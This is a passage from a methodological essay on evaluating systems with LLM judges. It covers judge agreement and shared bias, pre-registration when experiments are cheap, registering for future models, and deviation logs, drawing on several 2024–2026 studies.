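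For a benchmark, the kind of bias two judges share matters more than their overall correlation. Errors that favour neither system only pull the win rate towards 50%, but a shared preference for long answers would help GADMEC under both judges if its answers tend to be longer. Chacón Sartori and García didn't report the length-matched comparison with DeepSeek's verdicts, so their second judge doesn't help rule out length as the explanation.

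### Panels and rotation

Correlated errors also limit how much a panel can improve on a single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the majority vote was right on 72.0% of sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7%, clearly worse than its best member's 84.2%. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a panel of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with human consensus, and its best member had 0.75.

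Panels are still useful when researchers have no human labels to show which judge is best, because a vote protects them from picking a bad one. But researchers shouldn't count every vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues tested whether good answers beat bad ones on repeated samples of 100 pairs, with 10 judges voting on each pair. The result was significant in 79% of samples when the 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but in only 52% when each pair was treated as one observation.

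Zhu and colleagues propose a cheaper kind of panel, in which judges take turns. With five judges, the first scores questions 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second scores 2, 7, 12 and so on, and every judge scores the same number of questions. This costs no more than a single judge and balances out the judges' biases. With five calls per question, taking turns reduced the variance of scores by 30–35% compared with assigning judges at random.

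However, their model defines bias as a judge's distance from the pool's average, so it can't detect or remove a bias that all the judges share. And because only one judge scores each question, there are no paired verdicts to measure agreement with. Rotating judges is a good way to produce a score, but it doesn't test whether a conclusion holds under a second judge.

### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

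*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on answers in Indian languages. When choosing the better of two answers to health questions, the judges had an average kappa of 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. On a separate set of everyday questions, the judges' correlation with people was 58% of the correlation between people for how natural the language was, but 88% for whether an answer met checkable requirements.

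The test case probably falls in between. Its judging prompt covers factual correctness and evidence, which a person could check, but also clarity and completeness, which are more a matter of taste.

In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested experimentally whether making judges agree more brings their scores closer to human ratings. They had five judges apply rubrics (written scoring instructions) from three existing datasets and found the clauses that the judges disagreed about most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote only those clauses to make them clearer, without seeing any human ratings. It also rewrote an equal number of other clauses as a control. The researchers registered their hypotheses and the size of effect that would count before the main evaluation.

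The rewriting worked as intended on SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings. It raised Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among raters, by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while rewriting the control clauses had almost no effect. But the judges' rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the registered criteria.

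Agreement between the judges clearly increased, but there was no sign that their scores became more accurate, although the interval allows a small gain in agreement with people. The likely reason is that an unclear clause has several possible readings. Rewriting it commits all the judges to one of them, and without human ratings there's no guarantee that it's the one the experts meant.

A high kappa between Opus and DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that people would also prefer GADMEC's answers. It is better evidence that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of Opus.

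### A stricter criterion

Chacón Sartori and García require a second judge but don't define a successful replication. In practice they looked for results in the same direction from both judges, but a second judge with no preference would match the first about half the time. Three additions would make the requirement much stronger.

The registered plan should name the second judge, including its exact version, since providers update their models. Otherwise researchers could try several judges and report the one that agrees with the first. If they tried three that had no real preference and made independent errors, there would be an 88% chance that at least one matched the first judge's direction. The plan should also say whether the second judge sees each pair in the same order. The paper doesn't make this clear, and if the order is reused, a shared preference for the first answer could be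 mistaken for agreement.

Researchers should then rerun the full test on the second judge's verdicts, with the same clusters and threshold, and publish the p-values. If a claim counts only when it passes under both judges, using two judges requires no correction, because the extra condition can only reduce false positives. The condition will also miss more real effects, so researchers should report a failure under the second judge as "not confirmed", not as a refutation. The rerun should include the checks and secondary results that the conclusions rely on. In the test case, these are the length-matched comparison and GADMEC's losses to BM25, which DeepSeek never judged.

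The plan also needs a tolerance for the size of the effect. Chacón Sartori and García note that the win rates differ by at most 5 points, but 5 points is most of a 7-point lead. It would be better to set the limit relative to the lead, for example by requiring the second judge to preserve at least half of it. By that rule, five of the six comparisons replicate, with at least 78% of the original lead, and the hybrid's win in computer science fails with 29%. (Half is an arbitrary choice, and applying it to finished results is exploratory.)

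With 200 questions, no tolerance can be very precise. When two judges disagree on 13% of questions, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points, ignoring clusters. A 7-point lead would fall below half its size under the second judge about 9% of the time, even if both judges had the same underlying preference. Han and Kim also found that judges changed their own scores between runs, from 2% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 25% for GPT-6 Luna on the news summaries. Running each judge twice on a sample of questions would show how much of the gap between them is noise.

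## Pre-registration when data can be regenerated in minutes

Naming the second judge in advance only helps if the researchers haven't already seen its verdicts. In a clinical trial, outsiders can roughly check whether registration came before the results, because recruiting and treating patients takes months. LLM judges produce results much faster. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), two judges each gave 612 verdicts, one in 281 seconds and the other in 855. Han and Kim collected about 130,000 scores for their rubric experiment in 24 hours, for $237. A team could run a whole comparison, see the result, and register it as a prediction the same day.

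### What counts as pre-registration

Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* uses a definition of pre-registration from Lakens and colleagues. Under this definition, a pre-registration must describe the whole planned analysis, including the design, the measures, the data processing and which results would count for or against the hypothesis, and it must be "demonstrably created without access to the data".

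Public registries such as OSF and AsPredicted keep a dated copy of the plan, which helps show when it was written. Han and Kim instead used what they call a self-registration. They put their plan under a version-control tag and sealed the settings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone published the hash, but researchers can set the date on a version-control tag themselves. Chacón Sartori and García date their registration 19 May 2026 and describe it as part of their own release archive. If that is the only copy, readers have to take the date on trust.

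In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the study begins, so it will publish a null result too. A reporting checklist has authors describe their methods after the study and depends on their honesty. Released code lets others repeat the published analysis, but it usually contains only the version the authors kept.

### The case for committing in advance

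A judged benchmark involves many choices, most of which have several defensible options. These choices can change the result, and readers can't see which options the researchers tried and dropped. If the researchers pre-register their choices, readers can at least see which ones they made before seeing the results.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, applies this argument to experiments on how LLMs behave. It lists 28 such choices, from the model version to the treatment of outliers. To show that they matter, Vaccaro tested LLMs for anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards a number seen just beforehand. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications.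 The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6.

This range probably overstates a researcher's freedom, because each specification covers one model answering one question, and few people would publish a study that small. Averaging over the five questions would presumably narrow the range. But a team could still pick three models that happened to agree and report that anchoring holds "across three model families", which would look like a robustness check.

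Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, have stronger evidence because they could compare LLM results with human ones. They had 18 LLMs label texts for 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. In 94.4% of the cases where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. They call such errors "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended them. Ordinary p-hacking means trying different analyses of the same data until one is significant, but here the researcher's choices change the data.

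With 18 models and at least five prompts per task, each hypothesis had at least 90 chances to produce an error, so the 94.4% partly reflects the number of attempts. The error rate of a single attempt is more informative. GPT-4o, the most reliable of the 18, gave a false positive for 26% of these hypotheses, whereas perfect labels would have given none. All 18 models are now old, and current ones probably do better.

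The closest evidence for judges comes from *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026). Yorke kept GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to 500 prompts fixed and varied only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. The eight versions combined two sets of criteria, two output formats (reasoning first, or the verdict alone) and an optional description of the task. On a scale where 50 means the systems are level, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 53.0 and 53.9 with the four versions that asked for reasoning, and between 49.4 and 49.9 with the four that didn't. A researcher could therefore report either a slight lead for GPT-4.1 mini or no real difference, and defend the choice of prompt in both cases.

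A four-point shift in win rate can determine whether a result is significant. With 200 decided comparisons, going from a 54% win rate to 58% lowers the one-sided binomial p-value from 0.14 to 0.014.

Even rerunning the same prompt lets the researcher choose which result to report. Three identical runs of Yorke's default prompt, at temperature 0 with a fixed model version, gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Under the benchmark's own scoring method, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models in these runs.

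Other studies of judge prompts have mixed results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two prompts with the same meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, though 20 cases are too few to estimate the rate well. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that design choices rarely affected a judge's accuracy but greatly affected its leniency. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Leniency matters less in pairwise comparisons, though.

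Rerunning a published study doesn't reveal whether its setup was chosen for its result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that a setup chosen this way may well give the same result again.

It is less certain whether commitment solves the problem in practice. Maziarz cites a simulation in which flexibility in five choices common in psychology raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%, so limiting that flexibility could help a lot. But Maziarz describes the evidence on registered studies as mixed, partly because many plans are vague. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues concluded that a plan can meaningfully reduce p-hacking if it is detailed enough.

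### What a registration has to fix

For a judged benchmark, a sufficiently detailed plan would cover at least these fields:

| Field | What the plan should say |
|---|---|
| Judge version | The exact model identifier, and what to do if the provider withdraws it |
| Prompt | The full text, word for word, including any examples |
| Decoding | Temperature, reasoning settings, output limit and number of runs |
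| Answer order | Random or both orders, and how to combine verdicts that conflict |
| Ties | Whether the judge may call them, and how they count |
| Parsing failures | What makes a verdict unreadable, how many retries to allow, and what happens next |
| Exclusions | Which questions or answers to drop, such as refusals |
| Clusters | The clustering unit, with a label for every question |
| Test and sidedness | The one test that decides, and whether it is one-sided or two-sided |
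| Correction | Every confirmatory test, and the threshold they share |
| Second judge | Its exact version, and what counts as a successful replication |
| Pilot history | Every judge, prompt and system already tried, and what the results were |

Some of these choices look like technical details but can affect the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave all their judges the same output limit of 1,024 tokens. A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict can reach a tight limit before it finishes, and the software then stores a fragment as the verdict. Their software also has no default clustering unit, so users have to choose one before they can calculate an interval.

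The prompt can also change how many comparisons count. In Yorke's study, asking for only the verdict raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. A team that excludes ties would lose almost a third of its decided comparisons.

Rules for parsing failures can be simple. Thomas and colleagues retried each unreadable answer once before dropping it, and they discarded a model's results if more than half its answers were invalid.

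Chacón Sartori and García registered their four hypotheses, the test, whether it was one- or two-sided, the correction and how they would treat ties. They registered Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge but used Opus 4.7. Their summary of the plan doesn't mention a second judge, unreadable verdicts or pilot history.

Pilot history is the field researchers are most likely to leave out, because they don't usually think of pilots as results. Pilots are cheap. Those in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary between runs, cost about $33 and took under three hours. Trying 15 prompts before settling on one is normal development work, but readers need to know about it because the team may have chosen the fifteenth for giving the expected answer. A team should also keep its pilot questions out of the final test.

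Vaccaro's template allows staged designs, in which researchers write down what they will do under each possible pilot result. For a judged benchmark, a rule might be "if more than 30% of pilot verdicts are ties, use the second prompt".

The plan can also include several prompts or judges. Any single choice is somewhat arbitrary, so Vaccaro suggests registering a set with a rule for combining the results, and Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every registered setup. If Yorke's eight prompts had been a registered set, readers would have seen immediately that GPT-4.1 mini's lead depended on asking for reasoning.

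Even a complete plan can't stop researchers from choosing a favourable design before they register it. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking" and argues that it could leave a field with many carefully registered studies that contradict each other. In benchmarking, a team could register only the question types its method handles well, or leave out a strong competitor such as BM25.

### Running first and registering afterwards

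The most serious objection is that the plan's timing is meaningless when an experiment is cheap. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use LLMs as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Vaccaro quotes their 2023 version on pre-registering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds: "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". They reason that pre-registration works for traditional experiments because high fixed costs already make it hard to try many versions.

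In their February 2026 revision, Horton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could try prompts until one works and report only that one. They recommend reporting results for many variations of the prompt and publishing all the code, so that anyone can repeat the experiment for a few dollars.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes pre-registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a team can try. Researchers doing a meta-analysis can also reanalyse published studies almost for free, and many journals and funders now expect them to register their plans. Vaccaro also argues that public code leaves the checking to reviewers, who are short of time and would have to pay for the extra runs.

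This is a good argument that the problem is serious, but it doesn't show that pre-registration solves it. Nobody can prove they haven't already run an experiment that takes ten minutes on a public service. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilots and state that data collection hasn't begun, but Vaccaro concedes that they can lie. An honest team still benefits, because writing the plan stops it from fooling itself.

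Horton and colleagues' remedies are quite useful for judged benchmarks. If a team publishes its systems' answers, a sceptic can cheaply have them judged again with another prompt. But rejudging wouldn't reveal questions the team dropped or earlier sets of answers it discarded. Thomas and colleagues add that researchers can be selective about which variations they report. Registering the variations and publishing the answers would together cover more than either does alone.

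### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to restore the missing proof:

1. Develop the prompt and the analysis on current models.
2. Register both, along with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

Researchers outside the company that makes the new model can't have tried it before registering. The method also relies on the fact that tricks that work on one model often fail on the next.

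The test used two tasks with known answers. In one, models decided whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before the public had access to capable LLMs. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a researcher who wanted to show that a diet worked would try to push the reported figure up.

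They ran 20 models from four companies with 11 configurations, some with leading instructions and others with worked examples, unusual decoding settings or ten items per prompt. A configuration "hacked" a model if at least 3% of reviews came out as AI-written, or if the second day was lower in at least 53% of pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also hacked the next model released. The totals of valid results below are counts of the entries in their published results.

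| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Valid results | 197 | 184 |
| Hacks | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The two success rates are similar, but the evidence for the food diaries is weaker because the 53% threshold is very low. Thomas and colleagues chose it to detect small shifts, but a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, and a one-sided test at 0.05 requires 59. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. So the configurations mostly failed to manipulate the models, and many of the 44 "hacks" were probably due to chance.

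The 72.7% is close to the base rate, since 76% of all valid diary results were below the threshold. A configuration that had just hacked one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to hack the next. The protocol removed lucky results, but a fresh set of diaries would probably have done the same.

The peer reviews are better evidence. Only 12% of all results crossed the threshold, but after a hack the next model crossed it 26% of the time. Some of the hacks therefore seem to have been real effects that carried over to the next model, though the protocol still stopped most of them. However, there were only 23 cases, and three false alarms in 100 reviews would not be a notable result.

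Thomas and colleagues also used their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%. They note in a footnote that GPT 5.4 wasn't on the registered list of pilot models. Using it doesn't seem to have helped their result, because with the model before that, GPT 5.3, all five configurations would have failed on Grok.

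The protocol stopped at least 60% of hacks even when researchers tried to beat it by registering either the configuration with the strongest effect on the current model or the one that had worked on the most models so far. With models from only one company, it stopped at least half. Researchers could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked, although AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates. The median wait for a new model was only about 10 days.

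Waiting for a newer model isn't enough, because researchers could then search for a configuration that works on it. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one such configuration.

The main weakness is that tricks that work on most models will pass. The food-diary prompt with worked examples crossed the threshold on eight models, and in five of those cases it also did so on the next model.

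### Whether the protocol suits judges

Thomas and colleagues suggest using the protocol for LLM judges too, where it would stop a team from tuning the judge's prompt until its own system won. But a team could also keep generating sets of questions until one happened to favour its system. The system's answers to those questions may really be better, so a new judge would probably agree with the old one. In the test case, Opus and DeepSeek gave the same verdict on 77–87% of questions, so a set that favoured a system under one judge would probably favour it under the other. This problem couldn't arise in Thomas and colleagues' experiments, because both tasks had a known right answer and every hack was an error by the model.

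The questions therefore need to be new as well. The test case drew its questions from papers on arXiv, which receives new ones every day. The plan could have specified questions from the first papers posted in each combination of subfields after the registration date, which nobody could have used in a pilot before registering. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) did a weaker version of this in a series of nine studies with 775,680 judge calls. It fixed each study's analysis and success criterion in advance, and the series tested earlier results with fresh calls and on unseen items and prompts.

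A judge chosen by its release date may also be a bad one. Two of Thomas and colleagues' 20 models gave no usable results on the food diaries. The plan should therefore set a minimum level of agreement with people on a fixed set of labelled pairs, and call for trying the next release if a model falls short. A public leaderboard, by contrast, needs the same judge for every entry to keep scores comparable.

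The protocol would probably work best for choosing the second judge. A team could use a current model as its main judge and register "the first eligible model from another company" as the second, so that nobody could pick the second judge because it agrees with the first.

### The comparison with simulation studies

Statisticians had this problem before LLM judges existed, because they can regenerate the data in a simulation study whenever they like. In these studies, they generate artificial data with known properties to see how well different methods recover them. In *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) argue that pre-registration is still useful there, mainly because it lets readers see which conditions the researchers considered and why. They think it helps most in late-phase studies of mature methods and less in early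 studies of new ones, and they consider registered reports a particularly promising format.

Pre-registration arguably benefits judged benchmarks more than simulation studies. Researchers running a simulation can generate enough artificial data sets to nearly eliminate chance variation, so their main remaining freedom is the choice of conditions. With a judged benchmark, more calls to the judge only remove the noise in its verdicts. The chance variation from which questions the benchmark contains remains until someone adds more questions, preferably in new clusters.

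By Siepe and colleagues' reasoning, the test case should benefit relatively little from pre-registration, since it is an early study of a new method by the people who invented it. But its main result is a significance test with a corrected threshold, which makes sense only if the researchers chose the hypotheses in advance. The proposed standard requires pre-registration for every comparison of this kind. It would be more practical to require it only when a paper claims to have confirmed that one system is better, and to exempt early work that its authors call exploratory.

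## Deviation logs: recording departures from the plan

Studies rarely follow even a detailed plan exactly. A provider may withdraw a model, someone may find a bug, or the planned test may turn out to be a poor one. A deviation log is a dated list of these departures, with the reason for each. *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024), a guide for psychologists, defines a deviation as any discrepancy between what researchers registered and what they did in the final article. This includes both harmless and suspicious changes, so a long log isn't in itself a sign of bad research.

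### What an entry should record

Willroth and Atherton's template has a row for each deviation, recording its type, reason and timing, the plan's original wording, what changed, and an assessment of how much the deviation should affect the reader's interpretation. A separate part of the table lists "unregistered steps", which are decisions the plan left open. For a judged benchmark, an entry needs at least the date, the change, the reason for it, the results the team had already seen, and what the result would have been under the original plan.

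A team that has already seen results could have chosen a change to the plan for its effect on them. Willroth and Atherton's timing categories run from before data collection to after the results of the planned analysis are known. A judged benchmark has an extra stage, because the systems' answers exist before the judge's verdicts do. Someone who has read the answers knows which system writes longer ones and can guess how a new length check will turn out before the judge has scored anything. Each log entry should therefore say whether the questions, answers and verdicts existed when the plan changed, and whether anyone had looked at them.

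*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of language models, lists the date, reason, rule and outputs seen for every exception. While auditing their paper, the researchers noticed that one of their rules for labelling results could be read two ways. They chose the reading under which one claim failed over the one that would have left it inconclusive, and reported the totals under both.

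Reporting both results matters most when a finding is close to its threshold. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tested whether em-dashes became more common in congressional press releases after late 2022. The registered plan didn't specify how to combine the years. Pooling all the text gave a 1.55-fold increase, while averaging the yearly rates gave 1.43, which missed the registered threshold for an effect large enough to matter. Readers would not have known about the lower result if the log entry had said only "we pooled the years".

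### How to judge a change

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Lakens argues that researchers shouldn't treat every deviation as a problem. A deviation can lower or raise the severity of a test, which is roughly its ability to show that a claim is false. Asking how a deviation affects severity is more useful than asking whether the analysis still counts as confirmatory, a term that, as Rubin (2025) points out, has no agreed formal definition.

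Amendments made before any data exist are the easiest to accept. In *Update your preregistration*, the psychology repository PsychArchives tells researchers to submit a new version of the plan, which gets its own timestamp while the old version stays on record. Once they have had access to the data, they should report deviations instead.

If a provider withdraws the registered judge, the team is forced to change the plan, but it may have several replacements to choose from and could pick the one that gives the most favourable results. Naming a fallback judge in the original plan removes that choice.

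Errors should be corrected, but people tend to look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. The entry should therefore include how the error was found and the result before and after the correction.

Changes made after seeing the results need the most scrutiny. Willroth and Atherton suggest asking whether the change was strictly necessary and, if not, whether it unequivocally improves the research. If neither is true, they advise keeping the registered analysis as the main one and adding the alternative as a supplement. Their example of a change to avoid is switching a test from two-sided to one-sided.

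### The log of the May 2026 study

Chacón Sartori and García date their registration 19 May 2026 and an addendum 23 May. They also kept a running deviation log. The registration fixed the four main hypotheses, and the addendum added the length-matched comparison and the tests of GADMEC with parts removed. The log covers later analyses and two departures from the registered design: Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 as the judge, and each field had 200 questions instead of 100. The paper gives no reason or date for either change.

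Doubling the sample can change a p-value substantially. If a system wins 58 of 100 comparisons, the one-sided binomial p-value is 0.067. If it wins 116 of 200, the win rate is the same but the p-value is 0.014.

Doubling the number of questions would shrink the standard error by 29% if the questions were independent, but by less if the extra ones come from the same 10 combinations of subfields. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.01, roughly what the study's figures imply, the reduction is 26%. With a correlation of 0.2, it is only 7%.

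If the team settled on 200 questions before judging any, the change made the test better. If it judged 100, found the p-value disappointing and then added 100 more, the published p-values are too small. Testing independent questions after the first 100 and again after all 200 raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8% with a threshold of 0.05, and from 1.25% to about 2.1% with a threshold of 0.0125. There is no sign that this happened, but the paper's brief mention of the change doesn't rule it out. The dates of the decision and the first verdict would show whether the team chose 200 before judging began.

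Entry 7 of the log records the predicted win rates for the hybrid of GADMEC and BM25. The researchers wrote the entry before judging the hybrid, so it works like a small registration. The judging was a fair test of their forecasts but a weaker test of the hybrid, which they had designed after seeing the main results on the same questions. They label the analysis exploratory. The date of the predictions is unclear because the methods section places them in the addenda instead of the log.

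Dates can also be too coarse to show the order of events. The addendum was supposed to set its analyses before judging began, but the paper converts the cost of all its judging at the exchange rate for 23 May, the date of the addendum. The researchers may only have looked up the rate for that day. If they were already judging by then, however, only a time of day could show whether the addendum came first.

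### The change the paper doesn't list

The most important departure is the switch from the registered cluster bootstrap to the wild-cluster bootstrap, which the paper's summary of the log leaves out. The researchers didn't hide the change, but they never call it a deviation, and a reader has to compare the methods with the results to notice it. The full log may have an entry for it. A complete one would look something like this:

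| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Not stated in the paper |
| Change | The wild-cluster bootstrap decides significance, replacing the one-sided cluster bootstrap |
| Reason | The registered test gives too many false positives with 10 clusters |
| Results already seen | Not stated in the paper |
| Result under the original plan | Two of the four comparisons pass 0.0125, compared with one under the new test |

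By Willroth and Atherton's criteria, the change is easy to defend, since it improved the analysis. Logging it would have cost the researchers nothing.

A log should also record analyses that a team ran but didn't report. Chacón Sartori and García mention a second hybrid, tested only in materials science, that gave word matching a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3. Their cost log includes the cost of judging it, but the paper's tables don't include its result. Materials science is the field where the first hybrid did worse than BM25, so readers would want to know whether the higher weight helped.

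### A fuller log: the essay-scoring audit

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 LLMs as graders on 2,377 essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, and 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP. Each judge scored each essay at least three times, except that one judge dropped out before the English essays. The study made 110,571 calls to the judges and cost about $460.

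The log has 33 numbered entries. The paper prints the ten that affect an analysis or a claim, and leaves matters like licensing and infrastructure to the full version. The printed entries include all four kinds of change.

Sunkavalli made one change to the plan before computing the relevant results. The study was testing whether LLMs show more "halo" than people, meaning that a grader's overall impression of an essay affects the separate scores for grammar, argument and so on. The published figures for human graders were behind a paywall and Sunkavalli couldn't verify them, so the study used ASAP's own trained graders instead.

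The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, which forced a departure from the plan. Sunkavalli kept the model's Portuguese scores but didn't replace it, because the plan ruled out substitutes for models in the version comparisons. The paper reports the affected analysis with and without Claude Sonnet 4.

The first version of the halo calculation mistakenly compared raw scores with residuals (what remains after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the grader's harshness). A quality check caught the mismatch before Sunkavalli finalized the method. The printed entry omits the faulty version's result, so readers can't tell whether the correction raised or lowered it.

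The change made after seeing results also concerned halo. In the registered comparison, the judges' average halo was 0.264 and the human graders' was 0.148, a difference of 0.116 against a required margin of 0.10. But the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays and the human figure from English ones. Sunkavalli then collected 7,700 more scores to compare both groups on the same essays and criteria, and the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human graders. On the other, the figures were 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59.

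The paper gives more weight to the second comparison but labels it exploratory and treats the question as unresolved. Sunkavalli also admits that if the original prediction had failed, perhaps nobody would have run the extra check. A check that researchers run only on some results can bias a paper even if the check itself is sound.

The abstract highlights two registered predictions that failed. One was about updates to the judges. The other was that correcting for the judges' harshness would change which judge agreed best with human scores. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well short of the 0.107 needed to rule out chance.

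The paper's table of outcomes lists a third failed prediction, that judges would be as accurate as a second trained grader. The best judge was that accurate on one of four sets of English essays. The plan hadn't said how many sets were enough, so Sunkavalli disclosed both readings of the prediction and applied the stricter one.

### Checking that the judge hasn't changed

A provider can change the model behind a model name without telling users. To detect this, Sunkavalli used "identity canaries", a fixed set of 12 essays that each judge was meant to score at temperature 0 at three points in the study. A shift in the scores would have stopped data collection and voided the affected data.

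Sonnet 4 failed this check because the provider refused all 12 requests. Anyone calling the model would have noticed the refusals, so this failure doesn't show that the check can catch a silent change. Sonnet 4 had also completed only one clean round, 2.8 minutes before its last Portuguese essay, so there is no evidence that the model was the same at the start.

The study also measured how openly announced new versions differ. On the 1,000-point scale for the Portuguese essays, the average score changed as follows:

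| Old version | New version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a team can't predict the effect of an update from the effect of the previous update. Sunkavalli reached every model through one hosting service, so changes in how that service ran the models may have contributed.

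In four of the five cases, the update changed agreement with human scores as well as harshness. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change harshness but not agreement, so that ordinary monitoring would miss them. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but reliably detecting the small Opus shift would take about 100 essays.

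Harshness mostly cancels out in pairwise comparisons, so these figures don't imply that moving from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 changed GADMEC's win rates much. A better check for a pairwise benchmark is to give both versions the same answer pairs and see whether the changed verdicts favour one system. If Opus 4.6 was still available, Chacón Sartori and García could also have had it judge their four registered comparisons, which would have given them the result under the original plan at little expense.

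### How often deviations go unreported

Undisclosed deviations were the norm among early registered studies in psychology. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 studies from the journal *Psychological Science* with their plans. Two studies had no deviations, one disclosed all of its deviations, and the other 24 had at least one that they didn't fully disclose. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the exclusion criteria.

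Many of the deviations that Claesen and colleagues counted were small. One study recruited 81 children instead of 80 by mistake, and disclosed it. Claesen and colleagues didn't measure how much the deviations affected the results, so their figures don't show that 24 of the 27 studies reached unreliable conclusions.

Later evidence is not much more encouraging. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four manuscripts, 28% of its sample, either followed the plan or disclosed every deviation. In a study of brain-recording research described in The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, 15 of 92 published papers fully followed their registrations. Peter Clayson, who led that study, suspects that busy researchers don't bother to report small changes they think won't matter.

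Medicine has much larger samples. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined results from 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% had a discrepancy in the primary outcome, the main result a trial sets out to measure. The estimate includes disclosed changes because many of the underlying reviews didn't record whether changes were disclosed. In *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, 45 of 102 primary outcomes differed from the registered version, and the researchers justified none of the changes.

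These changes may also favour the treatment. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that 130 of 389 trials had changed their primary outcome, and that these trials reported effects 16% larger on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 27%). The comparison is between different trials, so the changes may not have caused the difference. When Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two treatment groups, the difference shrank to 4% and was no longer significant.

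Researchers may not report deviations because they expect editors to penalize them. Willroth and Atherton contacted 170 psychology editors and report results from 34, who rated how a deviation would affect their view of a paper from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average rating was 3.3 if the researchers reported the deviation and 1.3 if a reviewer discovered it. The editors who answered may care more about openness than most, but the gap is large.

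### What a log can't show

Readers can find a change missing from the log only by comparing the paper with the original plan. This comparison reveals the change of decision test in the May 2026 study. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the comparison easy by reprinting its four plans in full, with dated amendments. A program checked that the reprinted wording matches the originals.

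By contrast, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, reports its main deviations but provides the list of smaller ones only on request. Readers have to trust the researchers' judgement that the smaller deviations don't matter.

Peer review does not reliably catch departures from the plan. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* describes a trial in which medical journals sent reviewers information about each study's registration, with no detectable benefit. Software such as the tool presented in *RegCheck* (2026) might help. It uses a language model to find the matching passages in a plan and a paper, and people then decide whether they conflict.

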